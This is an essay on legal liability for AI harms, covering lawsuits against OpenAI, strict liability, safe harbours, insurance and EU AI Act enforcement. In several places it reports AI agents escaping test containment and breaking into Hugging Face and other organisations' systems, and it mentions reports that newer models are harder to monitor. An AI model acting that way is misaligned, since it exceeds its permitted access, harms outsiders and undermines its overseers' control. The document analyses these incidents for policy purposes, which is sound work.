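A new California law bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). This makes it much clearer who is responsible, but does not clarify what the defendant was required to do. A plaintiff must still prove every part of the claim, including knowledge where the law requires it, and the defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability.

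On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a separate case accusing OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). According to the complaint, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

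If other laboratories do have the same problem, that is relevant to whether OpenAI fell below normal practice, but normal practice may itself be careless. Under public nuisance law, liability depends on whether the company interfered substantially and unreasonably with the public's rights. No court has settled what that means for an AI test, so OpenAI would have difficulty predicting whether it would be liable.

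The amount at stake is just as uncertain. California wants OpenAI to give up profits and pay $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The penalty would be $200,000 if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, but $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled users separately. California courts decide case by case what counts as one violation, so even a company that expected to lose could not calculate what it would owe.

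Neither lawsuit directly decides who must compensate an organisation that an AI agent has attacked. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

### Bills in Congress and OpenAI's proposal

Members of Congress began making proposals soon after the LASST lawsuit. On 30 September, senators from both parties called for companies that make or use advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when someone misuses those models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. A week later, a House Democrat published a draft that would make it easier for victims to sue developers, and the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented a broader plan for catastrophic risks on the same day, as Law360's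 *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports.

These proposals address different parts of the problem. Making it easier to sue raises the chance that a careless company pays damages, but courts would still have to decide what counts as careful. Criminal liability would need a much more precise definition of misuse, since American courts review criminal statutes for vagueness more strictly than economic regulation. A law that makes both developers and users liable has to specify how they divide the damages, or they will start every case by disputing their shares.

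OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated a liability framework. According to Stanciuc's account of the debate in Brussels, it would cover companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. As with other capability tests, a provider could tell whether it was covered only after testing its model, and it would have to know how difficult an attack must be to count. The framework would also exclude most of the lawsuits against OpenAI, because a chatbot can give deadly medical advice without being able to carry out a cyberattack. It could, however, cover the companies behind capable open models, which Altman has said will bring a "tidal wave" of cybersecurity problems. OpenAI has a commercial interest in which companies the framework covers, though that doesn't make its scope wrong.

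*Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in October the White House ordered Anthropic and other leading AI companies to disclose known incidents involving rogue agents and help affected organisations repair the damage. The order could help victims much sooner than a lawsuit would, but it doesn't entitle them to any particular amount of compensation.

### Should advanced AI count as ultrahazardous?

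American courts apply strict liability to a few activities that remain very dangerous even when everyone is careful, such as blasting with dynamite or handling nuclear waste. Lawyers call these activities ultrahazardous or abnormally dangerous. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI belongs in this category. AI companies themselves say that their models are getting better at breaking into computer systems and that safeguards will remain imperfect. If careful testing can't remove the risk, Porcaro sees little reason to make judges study the latest research to decide how much testing was reasonable, and would instead make the company pay for the harm however careful it was.

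Advanced AI only partly fits the legal test for abnormally dangerous activities. Under an influential summary of American tort law, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm despite reasonable care and is not in common use. Porcaro accepts that stolen data and financial loss are not physical harm, although a cyberattack on a hospital could cause some. Common use is probably a bigger obstacle. Asking a chatbot for a recipe is now about as ordinary as driving a car, which courts don't treat as abnormally dangerous. Running hundreds of agents that can attack computers, with safeguards switched off, is far less ordinary. The argument therefore works much better for particular activities than for advanced AI as a whole.

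#### Open models

Kahn lists several dangers of strict liability, including that it could restrict open-source AI. If a developer had to pay for every attack that strangers carried out with its published weights, it would probably stop publishing capable models. Researchers and small companies would then depend more on a few large providers.

Defenders of strict liability could answer that this is the rule's purpose, and that if the harm from publishing a model is greater than the developer is willing to pay for, perhaps it shouldn't publish. That is persuasive if developers also receive the benefits, but the benefits of open models go largely to people who pay nothing for them. Porcaro's proposal partly avoids the difficulty by making the hosting company and the user jointly liable. But if someone downloads the weights and runs them at home, there may be no separate host, and the victim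 can sue only that person. Open developers therefore face less liability than the proposal's critics fear, which also leaves victims of open models with less protection than its supporters might hope.

#### Causation

Even under strict liability, the victim has to prove who caused the harm. This is usually easy after a quarry explosion, but a company that finds an intruder in its network may never learn which model the intruder used, or whether a person with ordinary tools could have done the same. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. A victim of a less visible attack might not have known whom to tell.

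In the care example, strict liability stopped working once victims recovered damages in half of cases or fewer. Victims of attacks with open models could easily recover less often than that. Recovery should be much more common for harm by agents on a provider's own servers, if the law requires the provider to keep logs and hand them over. Congress could copy the EU's disclosure rules for this purpose without copying its test of defectiveness.

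#### Innovation

The example also helps answer the objection that strict liability would hold back useful products. Suppose the provider would earn 12 from releasing its model. With medium care, care and harm together cost 15. Under a clear fault rule, the provider pays only the 5 for care and releases the model, although society loses 3. Under strict liability, it would have to pay the full 15, so it would not release the model.

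Now suppose the public would also gain 10 that the provider can't charge for, for example from free tools or scientific discoveries. The model is then worth 22 to society and costs 15, so society would benefit from its release. Strict liability still stops the release, because the provider compares the 15 with only its own 12. The objection is therefore strongest for models with large benefits for people who don't pay. It is weaker for a subscription service whose provider can raise its prices to cover accidents.

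Kahn also mentions that strict liability might push AI companies into their customers' markets. A model provider that has to pay for a hospital software firm's mistakes may prefer to build the hospital software itself, where it can control how people use the model. This could improve safety, since one company would see the whole system, but it would also reduce competition.

Strict liability might also discourage useful safety tests. OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, and developers need such tests to learn whether their models can carry out attacks. But a laboratory can run most of them without a connection to the outside world, and it would pay nothing if the agents stayed inside. Liability for escapes gives it a reason to improve containment without requiring it to stop testing.

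#### A narrower rule

If judges were to declare an activity ultrahazardous only after an accident, providers would learn too late that their precautions didn't protect them from liability. A statute could specify in advance which activities carry strict liability. The best candidate is a provider's own operation of agents that can attack computer systems, in tests or in commercial use, because the provider controls the safeguards and holds the logs, and the victims are outsiders who never agreed to the risk. Ordinary product or fault-based liability would still apply to developers that only publish weights and to chatbot providers when a conversation causes harm.

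The statute would have to define those agents by something a company can check before it starts them, such as their score on a published test. The provider would then know in advance that it must pay for any break-in, though not how much.

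## Linking compliance to liability through safe harbours, caps and insurance

A provider whose model falls under ordinary fault-based or product liability cannot know in advance how a court will judge its precautions. It can usually find out what the safety rules require, so it will want to know whether following them protects it if someone sues. Legislators and courts can give compliance four different effects:

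| Effect of compliance | What happens in court | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | The company pays anyway | A quarry with a valid blasting licence |
| Evidence | The court weighs compliance with everything else | Most American product claims |
| Presumption | The company wins unless the victim proves the rules inadequate or shows that it withheld information | Texas law on products that meet mandatory federal safety standards |
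| Bar | The claim fails | American medical devices with full federal approval |

Breaking a safety rule usually affects liability more than following one. In many American states, a breach that causes the kind of harm the rule was meant to prevent is enough to establish fault or a defect, while compliance is only evidence of safety. This is less unfair to companies than it may look, because most safety rules are minimums. They cover the dangers their drafters thought of, and a company often learns of new dangers before the regulator does.

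### Compliance under the EU directive

The EU's Product Liability Directive also gives breach more weight than compliance. A court presumes that a product was defective if the victim shows that it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the harm they suffered. The court takes compliance with every requirement into account, but does not presume anything in the provider's favour because of it.

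Compliance is a defence only if the law itself required the defect. Suppose a statute limited chatbot answers about medicines to 50 words, and a patient was harmed because an answer omitted a warning. The provider could use the defence if it proved that the word limit caused the omission. The defence would not cover a feature that the law merely allowed, or a measure that the provider adopted from the Code of Practice, which is voluntary.

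It is harder to tell which breaches of the AI Act would trigger the presumption. A medical AI system that fails the Act's accuracy requirements and injures a patient is a fairly clear case. But most duties for general-purpose models concern the provider's conduct and paperwork. In the Kumma example, a missing summary of training data would be unrelated to the child's burns. A missing assessment of systemic risk is more serious, but the family would struggle to show that the duty to assess such risk was meant to prevent bedroom fires.

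The ban on AI systems that produce intimate images of real people without consent might be more useful to victims. Someone with a medically recognised psychological injury could argue that the provider broke a mandatory requirement written to protect people like them. The presumption works best where the law names a specific harm, so specific duties give providers more certainty about what to do but also make claims against them easier when they fail to comply.

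### When federal approval bars a lawsuit

In 1996 a Medtronic balloon catheter burst inside Charles Riegel's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond the pressure limit on its label, and Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued under New York law, alleging among other things that the design was defective. The catheter had been through premarket approval, the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) most demanding review for medical devices.

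In *Riegel v Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held 8–1 that the approval barred these claims. Congress had forbidden states to set safety requirements for devices "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The majority reasoned that a jury verdict against an approved design is such a requirement, because the company could avoid further verdicts only by changing the design. The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application and weighed the device's benefits against its risks. After approval, the manufacturer needed permission to make changes that affected safety. Patients could still sue under state law if the manufacturer had broken the federal requirements.

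In 1996 the US Supreme Court allowed a patient to sue Medtronic over a pacemaker part that had reached the market through a quicker form of FDA review. The FDA spent about 20 hours on a review of this kind. It had found the part substantially equivalent to an older product, but had not decided that the design was safe.

*Wyeth v Levine* (2009) concerned Phenergan, a nausea drug. A clinician injected it into Diana Levine's arm by a method that risked sending it into an artery. She developed gangrene, and doctors amputated her forearm. The FDA had approved the label, which warned of the danger but did not rule out that method. A jury awarded Levine about $7 million, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict six to three.

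Congress had not written a clause for prescription drugs like the one for devices. The Court also rejected Wyeth's argument that it could not obey both the FDA and Vermont law. FDA regulations allowed a company to strengthen a warning immediately and seek approval afterwards, and nothing showed that the agency would have refused a stronger one. The approved label was therefore a minimum, and Wyeth remained responsible for improving it.

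### What kind of review would justify a bar for AI

An AI provider today is in much the same position as Wyeth. It can immediately add a filter or change a chatbot's standing instructions without permission. Neither the AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires an authority to approve a general-purpose model before release, so a provider could hardly claim that a regulator had prevented it from making the model safer.

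To justify a complete bar on liability, a review would have to be much closer to the FDA's premarket approval. A public authority would have to test the model that the provider intends to release, with enough skilled staff to judge the results and the power to refuse approval. The bar would cover only the dangers examined, because an authority that tested whether a model helps people make biological weapons would learn nothing about its advice on epilepsy medicine. The protection would also have to end if the provider concealed results or released a materially different version.

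That last condition is awkward for software. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) points out that developers update their models almost every week. Requiring approval for every update would delay urgent safety fixes, but if no updates needed approval, the bar would soon protect a model that no reviewer had seen. A legislature could let providers tighten safeguards without approval and require it only for changes that might add risk, but then a victim could ask, as Levine did, why the provider had not tightened them sooner.

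*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, July 2026) is the most developed American proposal for outside review. The bill would make developers hire a licensed private verifier if they and their affiliates have more than $5 billion in revenue and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

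Like the FDA, the verifier would weigh benefits against risks, but it would depend on developers for business and would assess the company's framework and practices as well as its models. A good report from it would be useful evidence in a lawsuit over a catastrophe and might justify a presumption of reasonable care, but it would be a weak basis for dismissing the claim. It would not justify dismissing a claim about an ordinary conversation.

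### Offers of protection in exchange for transparency or certification

Some legislators have proposed protecting providers without requiring government approval. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, covering AI that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use to serve clients. A developer would have been immune from most claims over the AI's errors in that work if it published both the specification governing the model's behaviour and a description of the model's abilities and limits. The protection would not have covered recklessness or wilful misconduct.

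The condition would be very clear to the developer, which can easily check whether it has published a document. The arrangement also makes some sense for a radiologist, who can evaluate an AI system's reading of a scan and usually has insurance. But publishing a model's weaknesses doesn't remove them, and a patient might be left with a claim against a doctor who had no practical way to spot the error. The offer would not apply when people ask a chatbot for medical advice themselves. Congress has not passed the bill.

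California's SB 813 of 2025 would instead have authorised private organisations to certify AI models. An early version gave developers of certified models a defence against claims for injury or property damage. The legislature did not pass the bill that year, but it did pass SB 53, under which publishing a safety framework does not give developers immunity from compensation claims.

Ball, then a fellow at Fathom, a group that supported the California bill, set out the fullest case for such an arrangement. A government commission would license several competing private regulators. A developer that chose to join one would have to meet its standards and undergo an annual audit. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort (the law of compensation for wrongful harm) over misuse of its models by others. The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developers, and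 the private regulator could withdraw it for breaches.

Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. The victim of a telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, because such a basic technology has too many possible misuses for its supplier to be responsible for all of them. He also imagines a world where someone sells spring water that gives people human intelligence, and asks whether the seller should be liable for everything they do with it.

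The comparison is persuasive for remote consequences, such as a fraud whose planner used a chatbot to correct the spelling. It is less persuasive when the provider's own model supplied the dangerous instructions. A phone company doesn't compose its customers' calls, and the owner of the spring cannot stop the water from being used in a particular crime, but model providers do train their models to refuse some requests.

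Under Ball's proposal, the parties in many lawsuits would also argue about whether the harm resulted from "misuse" instead of whether the developer took reasonable care. OpenAI has already blamed a teenager's death on misuse of ChatGPT, and a court that accepted this description would have to dismiss the claim under the proposal. Accidents during a developer's own tests would be easier to classify. Ball would leave companies liable if a model escaped from a test environment and harmed outsiders, so his safe harbour would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face.

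To stop developers from choosing the most lenient private regulator, Ball would let the government revoke that regulator's licence, which would remove the safe harbour from every developer it covers. A careful company could therefore lose its safe harbour because of another company's accident. Its lawyer would have to monitor competitors whose safety records are mostly confidential.

#### Who would join

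The care example from the discussion of fault and strict liability shows who would accept such an offer. Suppose certification requires medium care, which costs 5, and then removes all liability. The example leaves out the certifier's fee.

| Liability without certification | Provider's lowest cost without certification | Cost with certification | Does it join? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts often find even careful providers liable | 12.3, with high care | 5 | Yes |
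| Victims rarely win | 4, with low care | 5 | No |
| Strict liability | 15, with medium care | 5 | Yes |

A voluntary safe harbour therefore attracts companies that already fear the courts, and may reduce their spending on excessive care. Where victims seldom win in court, it does not attract careless companies, which most need a higher standard. Ball wants his scheme to compete with existing liability law, but it can only compete well if that law is a real threat to companies.

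Full immunity may also be more generous than necessary. Suppose that, in the first row, certification creates only a presumption, which reduces the share of harms for which a medium-care provider is held liable from 80 to 20 percent. The provider still joins, because its total cost of 7 (5 for care and 2 in expected damages) is far less than 12.3. It takes the same care as it would with full immunity, but some victims recover their losses. Ball suggests a presumption as a possible variant, either for all tort claims or only for those above a limit such as $500 million in property damage.

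### Federal uniformity and state liability

American companies have also asked Congress to replace state AI statutes with national ones, which lawyers call preemption. This can greatly reduce legal uncertainty, since a provider would no longer have to compare several states' definitions and deadlines. But compensation claims mostly arise under state law too, and a badly drafted preemption clause could remove them along with the statutes.

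In June 2026 a group of House members led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated how people use AI. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that the draft would turn today's minimum protections into a maximum, and that state legislators had protected families while Congress stalled. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework, but opposed passing it unless Congress narrowed its preemption of state laws.

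The sponsors narrowed the preemption in July, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers covering outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois as the targets. States could still protect minors, regulate companies that deploy AI, and enforce "generally applicable laws" that do not target AI developers. The preemption has no expiry date, unlike the one in the June draft.

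Ordinary negligence and product liability law should fall under the exception for generally applicable laws, since it applies to other businesses as well as AI companies. However, the exception doesn't mention compensation claims, and the preemption clause extends to any "other requirement". Citing *Riegel*, a developer could argue that holding it liable for skipping an outside audit imposes a state audit requirement. The exception probably defeats that argument, but adding a sentence that preserves compensation claims would avoid several years of litigation over it.

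The bill does give verifiers express immunity. Nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for death or serious physical injury resulting from the verifier's wilful misconduct. The victim would need clear and convincing evidence of that misconduct, and a verifier that had followed its obligations could not be guilty of it. Few organisations might accept the work without some protection, because a single catastrophe could bankrupt them. But this immunity is so broad that a careless verifier's main risk would be losing its licence.

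The bill's sponsors argue that one national standard prevents "a patchwork of state regulations", in the words of the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. That is a good reason for a single incident report with a single deadline, from which victims would lose little, but a much weaker reason for removing liability. Manufacturers of cars and ladders already sell nationally under product liability laws that differ by state. A state legislature can also correct a gap in the law quickly, as California did when it barred defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy.

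*A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes Senate talks on a different bargain, led by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Developers would have a duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of certain unsafe models. The bill would also override state AI laws. No text was public in mid-September. Victims of a catastrophe would be worse off than they are now if the bill displaced state negligence law and did not let them sue for breach of the new duty.

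None of this is law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the House bill after its referral to two committees on 23 July, and any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

The White House has meanwhile tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge some of them in court. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has opposed every federal preemption effort since then and argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state laws. EPIC is right that an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but its claim about agencies is too broad, because a federal regulation can override state law when Congress has given the agency that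 power. For now, providers have to plan on the state laws remaining in force.

### Companies that cannot pay

Liability affects a company's decisions only up to the amount it can lose. In the care example, an accident causes harm of 100. Under strict liability, a provider with enough money chooses medium care. A provider with assets of 40 can lose no more than 40, so it faces these costs:

| Care | Cost of care | Chance of harm | Expected payment | Provider's total cost |
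|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 20% | 20% × 40 = 8 | 8 |
| Medium | 5 | 10% | 10% × 40 = 4 | 9 |
| High | 12 | 6% | 6% × 40 = 2.4 | 14.4 |

The provider chooses low care because medium care would cost it 5 and save it only 4 in expected payments. Medium care would reduce average harm by 10, but the other 6 of that benefit would go to victims whom the provider could never have paid in full. With these numbers, medium care is worth its cost to the provider only if it has assets of at least 50.

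Raising damages does not help when a provider cannot pay what it already owes. Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that the problem is not confined to tiny companies. A large company can deliberately create the same problem by putting a risky product into a subsidiary with few assets, unless a court holds the parent company responsible.

A statutory cap on damages has the same effect. If the law limited every provider's liability to 40, even the richest provider would face the costs in the table and choose low care. A legislature that wants a cap, perhaps so that companies can obtain insurance, therefore has to make providers take care by other means, such as inspections or a licence.

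A legislature could also make the provider buy insurance for the full 100. If the insurer charges the average harm at each level of care, the premium is 20, 10 or 6. Adding the cost of care gives totals of 20, 15 and 18, so even the provider with assets of 40 chooses medium care. But this works only if the insurer can see how careful the provider is. If the insurer charges everyone the same premium, medium care costs the provider an extra 5 without lowering its premium.

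### Nuclear power's layers of insurance

The United States has used caps, compulsory insurance and a shared fund for nuclear power since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Private companies had been reluctant to build reactors because a severe accident could bankrupt them, and insurers would not cover the whole risk. The government at first promised $500 million on top of $60 million of private insurance. The industry later took over most of the government's share.

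| Layer | Who pays | Current amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurer of the damaged reactor's site | $500 million |
| Shared fund | Operators of all large power reactors, after the accident | About $166 million for each reactor, or nearly $16 billion in total |
| Anything above that | Congress would decide | No fixed amount |

With about 95 reactors in the shared fund, the first two layers total a little over $16 billion, which is also the limit on liability. Operators would pay into the shared fund only after a sufficiently costly accident, in yearly instalments of up to about $25 million per reactor. In 2024 Congress renewed the Act until 2065.

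The arrangement makes claims easier in two ways. In a major accident, operators have to give up most of their usual defences, so victims need not prove negligence. The insurance also covers suppliers and others who might be legally responsible, so the money is available whichever of them is at fault. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No accident has ever required the shared fund.

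The weakness of the American scheme is its cap on liability. Compensation after the 2011 Fukushima disaster has exceeded 10 trillion yen, several times what the American layers of cover could provide. Critics regard the cap as a subsidy, because operators do not pay to insure the worst accidents. But operators have reasons besides liability to be careful, because a federal regulator licenses each reactor, keeps inspectors on site and can shut it down.

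A fund for AI catastrophes could use the same layers. If ten leading developers each promised $1.5 billion, they would have $15 billion for victims, and a victim of an AI agent's attack could claim without first proving which company's safety tests were inadequate. Each developer would also have a reason to watch the others, because it would help pay for their accidents. Ball notes that developers who share safety information directly may break antitrust law, so an independent body would probably have to collect it.

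Dividing the fund's costs among AI developers would be harder than in the nuclear industry, where operators are charged for each reactor. A flat fee per company would charge cautious and reckless developers the same amount, and a fee based on training compute would be too low for dangerous models trained with little compute. The fund would also need proof that a member's model caused the harm, which is much harder to get after a cyberattack than after a reactor accident.

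Ball's objections to lawsuits support such a fund better than they support immunity. He cites estimates that victims receive only about half of the money paid in American tort cases, compared with about 85 percent under the federal programme for vaccine injuries. Those figures are a reason to pay victims more efficiently rather than to leave them unpaid.

### What insurers will cover

Insurers have so far been cautious about generative AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley were asking regulators for permission to offer policies with AI exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general business liability cover. A company's ordinary insurance may therefore not cover its chatbot after the policy is renewed.

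A few insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London for losses from badly performing AI tools. For example, a policy might pay if a chatbot's rate of correct answers fell from 95 percent to 85 percent. This is a useful way to insure an uncertain product because the parties agree on a measurable failure before anything goes wrong. It suits a customer-service chatbot better than a general assistant, because nobody can list the questions a general assistant will be asked.

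*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) explains why some AI risks are much easier to insure than others. When an insurer can identify the victim and measure the loss, as with a chatbot's wrong answer to a customer, it can calculate a premium. It can also pay the victim without working out which company in a long supply chain was at fault. For catastrophes, private insurers usually need the state to cover losses above a limit.

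Even for modest losses, insurers have little claims history to work from, and last year's claims concern models that providers have since replaced. Insurers also have to predict how courts will rule, and actuaries cannot estimate how many claims will succeed while lawyers are unsure whether a court will judge a single answer or the whole model. Ball recalls that in the 1980s, uncertainty about American liability law made it hard for vaccine makers, aircraft makers and even day-care centres to find affordable insurance.

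Liability is also harder to insure when many customers rely on the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance of losing 1 unit in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay about 10 units a year and will almost never pay more than 20. If all 1,000 companies use one model and a single flaw hits them all at once, the average is still 10, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 units in the other. To cover that year, it would have to hold fifty times as much money, and it would charge its customers for doing so.

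If a law required every provider to insure against catastrophe and no insurer offered the cover, the requirement would amount to a ban. The government could prevent that by insuring the largest losses itself, as it once did for nuclear reactors. Tran questions whether taxpayers should support a private technology in this way when its public benefits are less clear than those of vaccines. A government that insured these losses could at least charge providers for the cover and, unlike a private insurer, order them to hand over their safety tests before it set the price.

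## Enforcing the rules and changing them

An insurer that covers AI providers has to guess what regulators and courts will require of them, because the statutes leave much of this open. Officials, judges and legislators fill in the details after a law takes effect, sometimes years later. Until then, each provider has to decide how careful to be, and its models may harm people if it guesses wrong.

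### How an open duty gains content

Suppose a laboratory tests whether its new model can break into computers, and the test machines have an internet connection. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it doesn't mention test environments. The laboratory's lawyer wants to know whether the connection breaches that duty. Several kinds of official act could help:

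| Official act | What it could tell the laboratory | How far the laboratory can rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | How the European Commission reads the duty | Fairly far with the Commission, but courts may disagree |
| Request for information | That officials are interested in test environments | Hardly at all, since a question isn't a ruling |
| Another provider's binding commitments | What satisfied the Commission in one case | Only as an example |
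| Decision with a fine | Which conduct broke the law, and why | Well, unless a court annuls it |
| Court ruling | What the article means | Fully, until legislators change the article |
| Amendment | What the new duty is | Fully, but the new words may need interpreting too |

More authoritative acts usually take longer. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened proceedings against the platform X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. In competition law, it fined Google in June 2017 for favouring its own shopping service, and Google lost its final appeal in September 2024. A ruling that slow would come too late for the AI model in dispute, though it would still clarify the rules for later models.

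While it waits, a laboratory can cut the connection and perhaps learn less from its test, or leave it on and risk a fine. Leaving it on also exposes the owners of any computers the model reaches to a risk they did not choose. Customers face uncertainty too. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, advises software teams to treat a model's availability in the EU as a separate project risk, because the Commission could restrict a model that their product depends on.

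### The Commission's powers

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released on or after that date, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Providers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models for testing and require a provider to reduce a risk. In serious cases, it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

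The two limits, €15 million and 3% of turnover, are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million, while a start-up with a turnover of €20 million could in theory be fined €15 million, three quarters of its annual sales. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, but without earlier cases a provider can calculate only the maximum fine.

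Some breaches are easy to avoid, such as refusing the Commission access to a model or giving it wrong, incomplete or misleading answers. Cornelißen notes that the Commission can fine providers for these. Before ordering changes to a model, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue with the provider, who can offer commitments that the Commission can then make binding.

The enforcement procedure is much more precise than the duties it enforces. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives legal certainty as a reason for several of its provisions. When the Commission demands access to a model, it must specify the technical means and the deadline. The access may extend to source code and model weights, and the Commission can make the provider switch off logging of what the Commission's evaluators do. A provider accused of a breach has at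 least 21 days to reply to the preliminary findings and receives the documents cited in them, with confidential passages removed. Limitation periods restrict how long the Commission can wait before issuing or collecting a fine.

Two other provisions leave providers less secure. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market based on a provisional finding, before it opens formal proceedings. It can also reopen a closed case, for example if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

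Companies had some warning of this procedure. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission opened consultation on draft implementing regulation* records that the Commission invited comments on a draft from 12 March to 9 April 2026. But the final version entered into force only on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. That was eight days after the powers it regulates took effect.

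Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for using these powers had 36 staff in late July. The experts behind the Code of Practice wanted 100 for the AI Office's safety unit. A small staff adds to providers' uncertainty, because officials can examine only a few cases closely and providers in the other cases get no answer.

The Office has tried to make up for this by collecting information from outsiders. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) describes three new channels: one for complaints from the public, one for whistleblowers, and one for companies that build on a model and think its provider has broken the rules. A toymaker such as FoloToy could use the third if a model's provider refused to explain what the model could do.

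### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, describes supervision before that date as very cooperative. The Office assumed in its requests that companies had used that period to check whether the Act covered them, prepare their documents, and either sign the Code of Practice or comply in another way.

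Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports, citing the Commission's Henna Virkkunen, that officials asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevented people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. Separately, officials asked more than 30 companies about copyright compliance, including companies that had not published the required summary of training data. If a company ignores such a request, the Commission can send a second one, and ignoring that can lead to a fine.

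Virkkunen added that some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. According to Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office prefers to begin with these "technical compliance dialogues". They probably give participants quick and useful answers, but competitors learn nothing from them unless the Commission publishes the conclusions. The dialogues can therefore reduce one company's uncertainty without making the law any clearer.

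A series of incidents then made the requests more pointed. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Google model had also entered three companies' systems during a test. Cornelißen writes that by 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A day later, a Commission spokesperson publicly raised the possibility of recalls.

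In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* confirms that officials asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what the company had changed since. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), they also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor.

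The Commission's account of 25 November mentions its "first enforcement actions" but no finding of a breach and no fine. This proves little after less than four months, since the case against X took two years. According to Uuk's summary of their open letter, three civil society groups already want the Commission to go beyond questions to evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. They also object that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check claims about training compute and test results.

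#### What providers could learn

The laboratory's lawyer can infer from this that officials regard containment during testing as part of a provider's risk management. Handing over documents voluntarily doesn't protect a company from a formal request. A missing summary of training data also attracts attention, but is easy to fix.

But nobody has told the laboratory how much containment is enough. It doesn't know whether it may leave the internet connection on if an employee watches the test, or whether a single escape is a breach of the rules if the precautions were good. Thomas Regnier, the Commission spokesperson whom Cornelißen quotes, said that incident reports must be precise about the measures a company plans to take, but providers can't learn from this which measures would satisfy the Commission.

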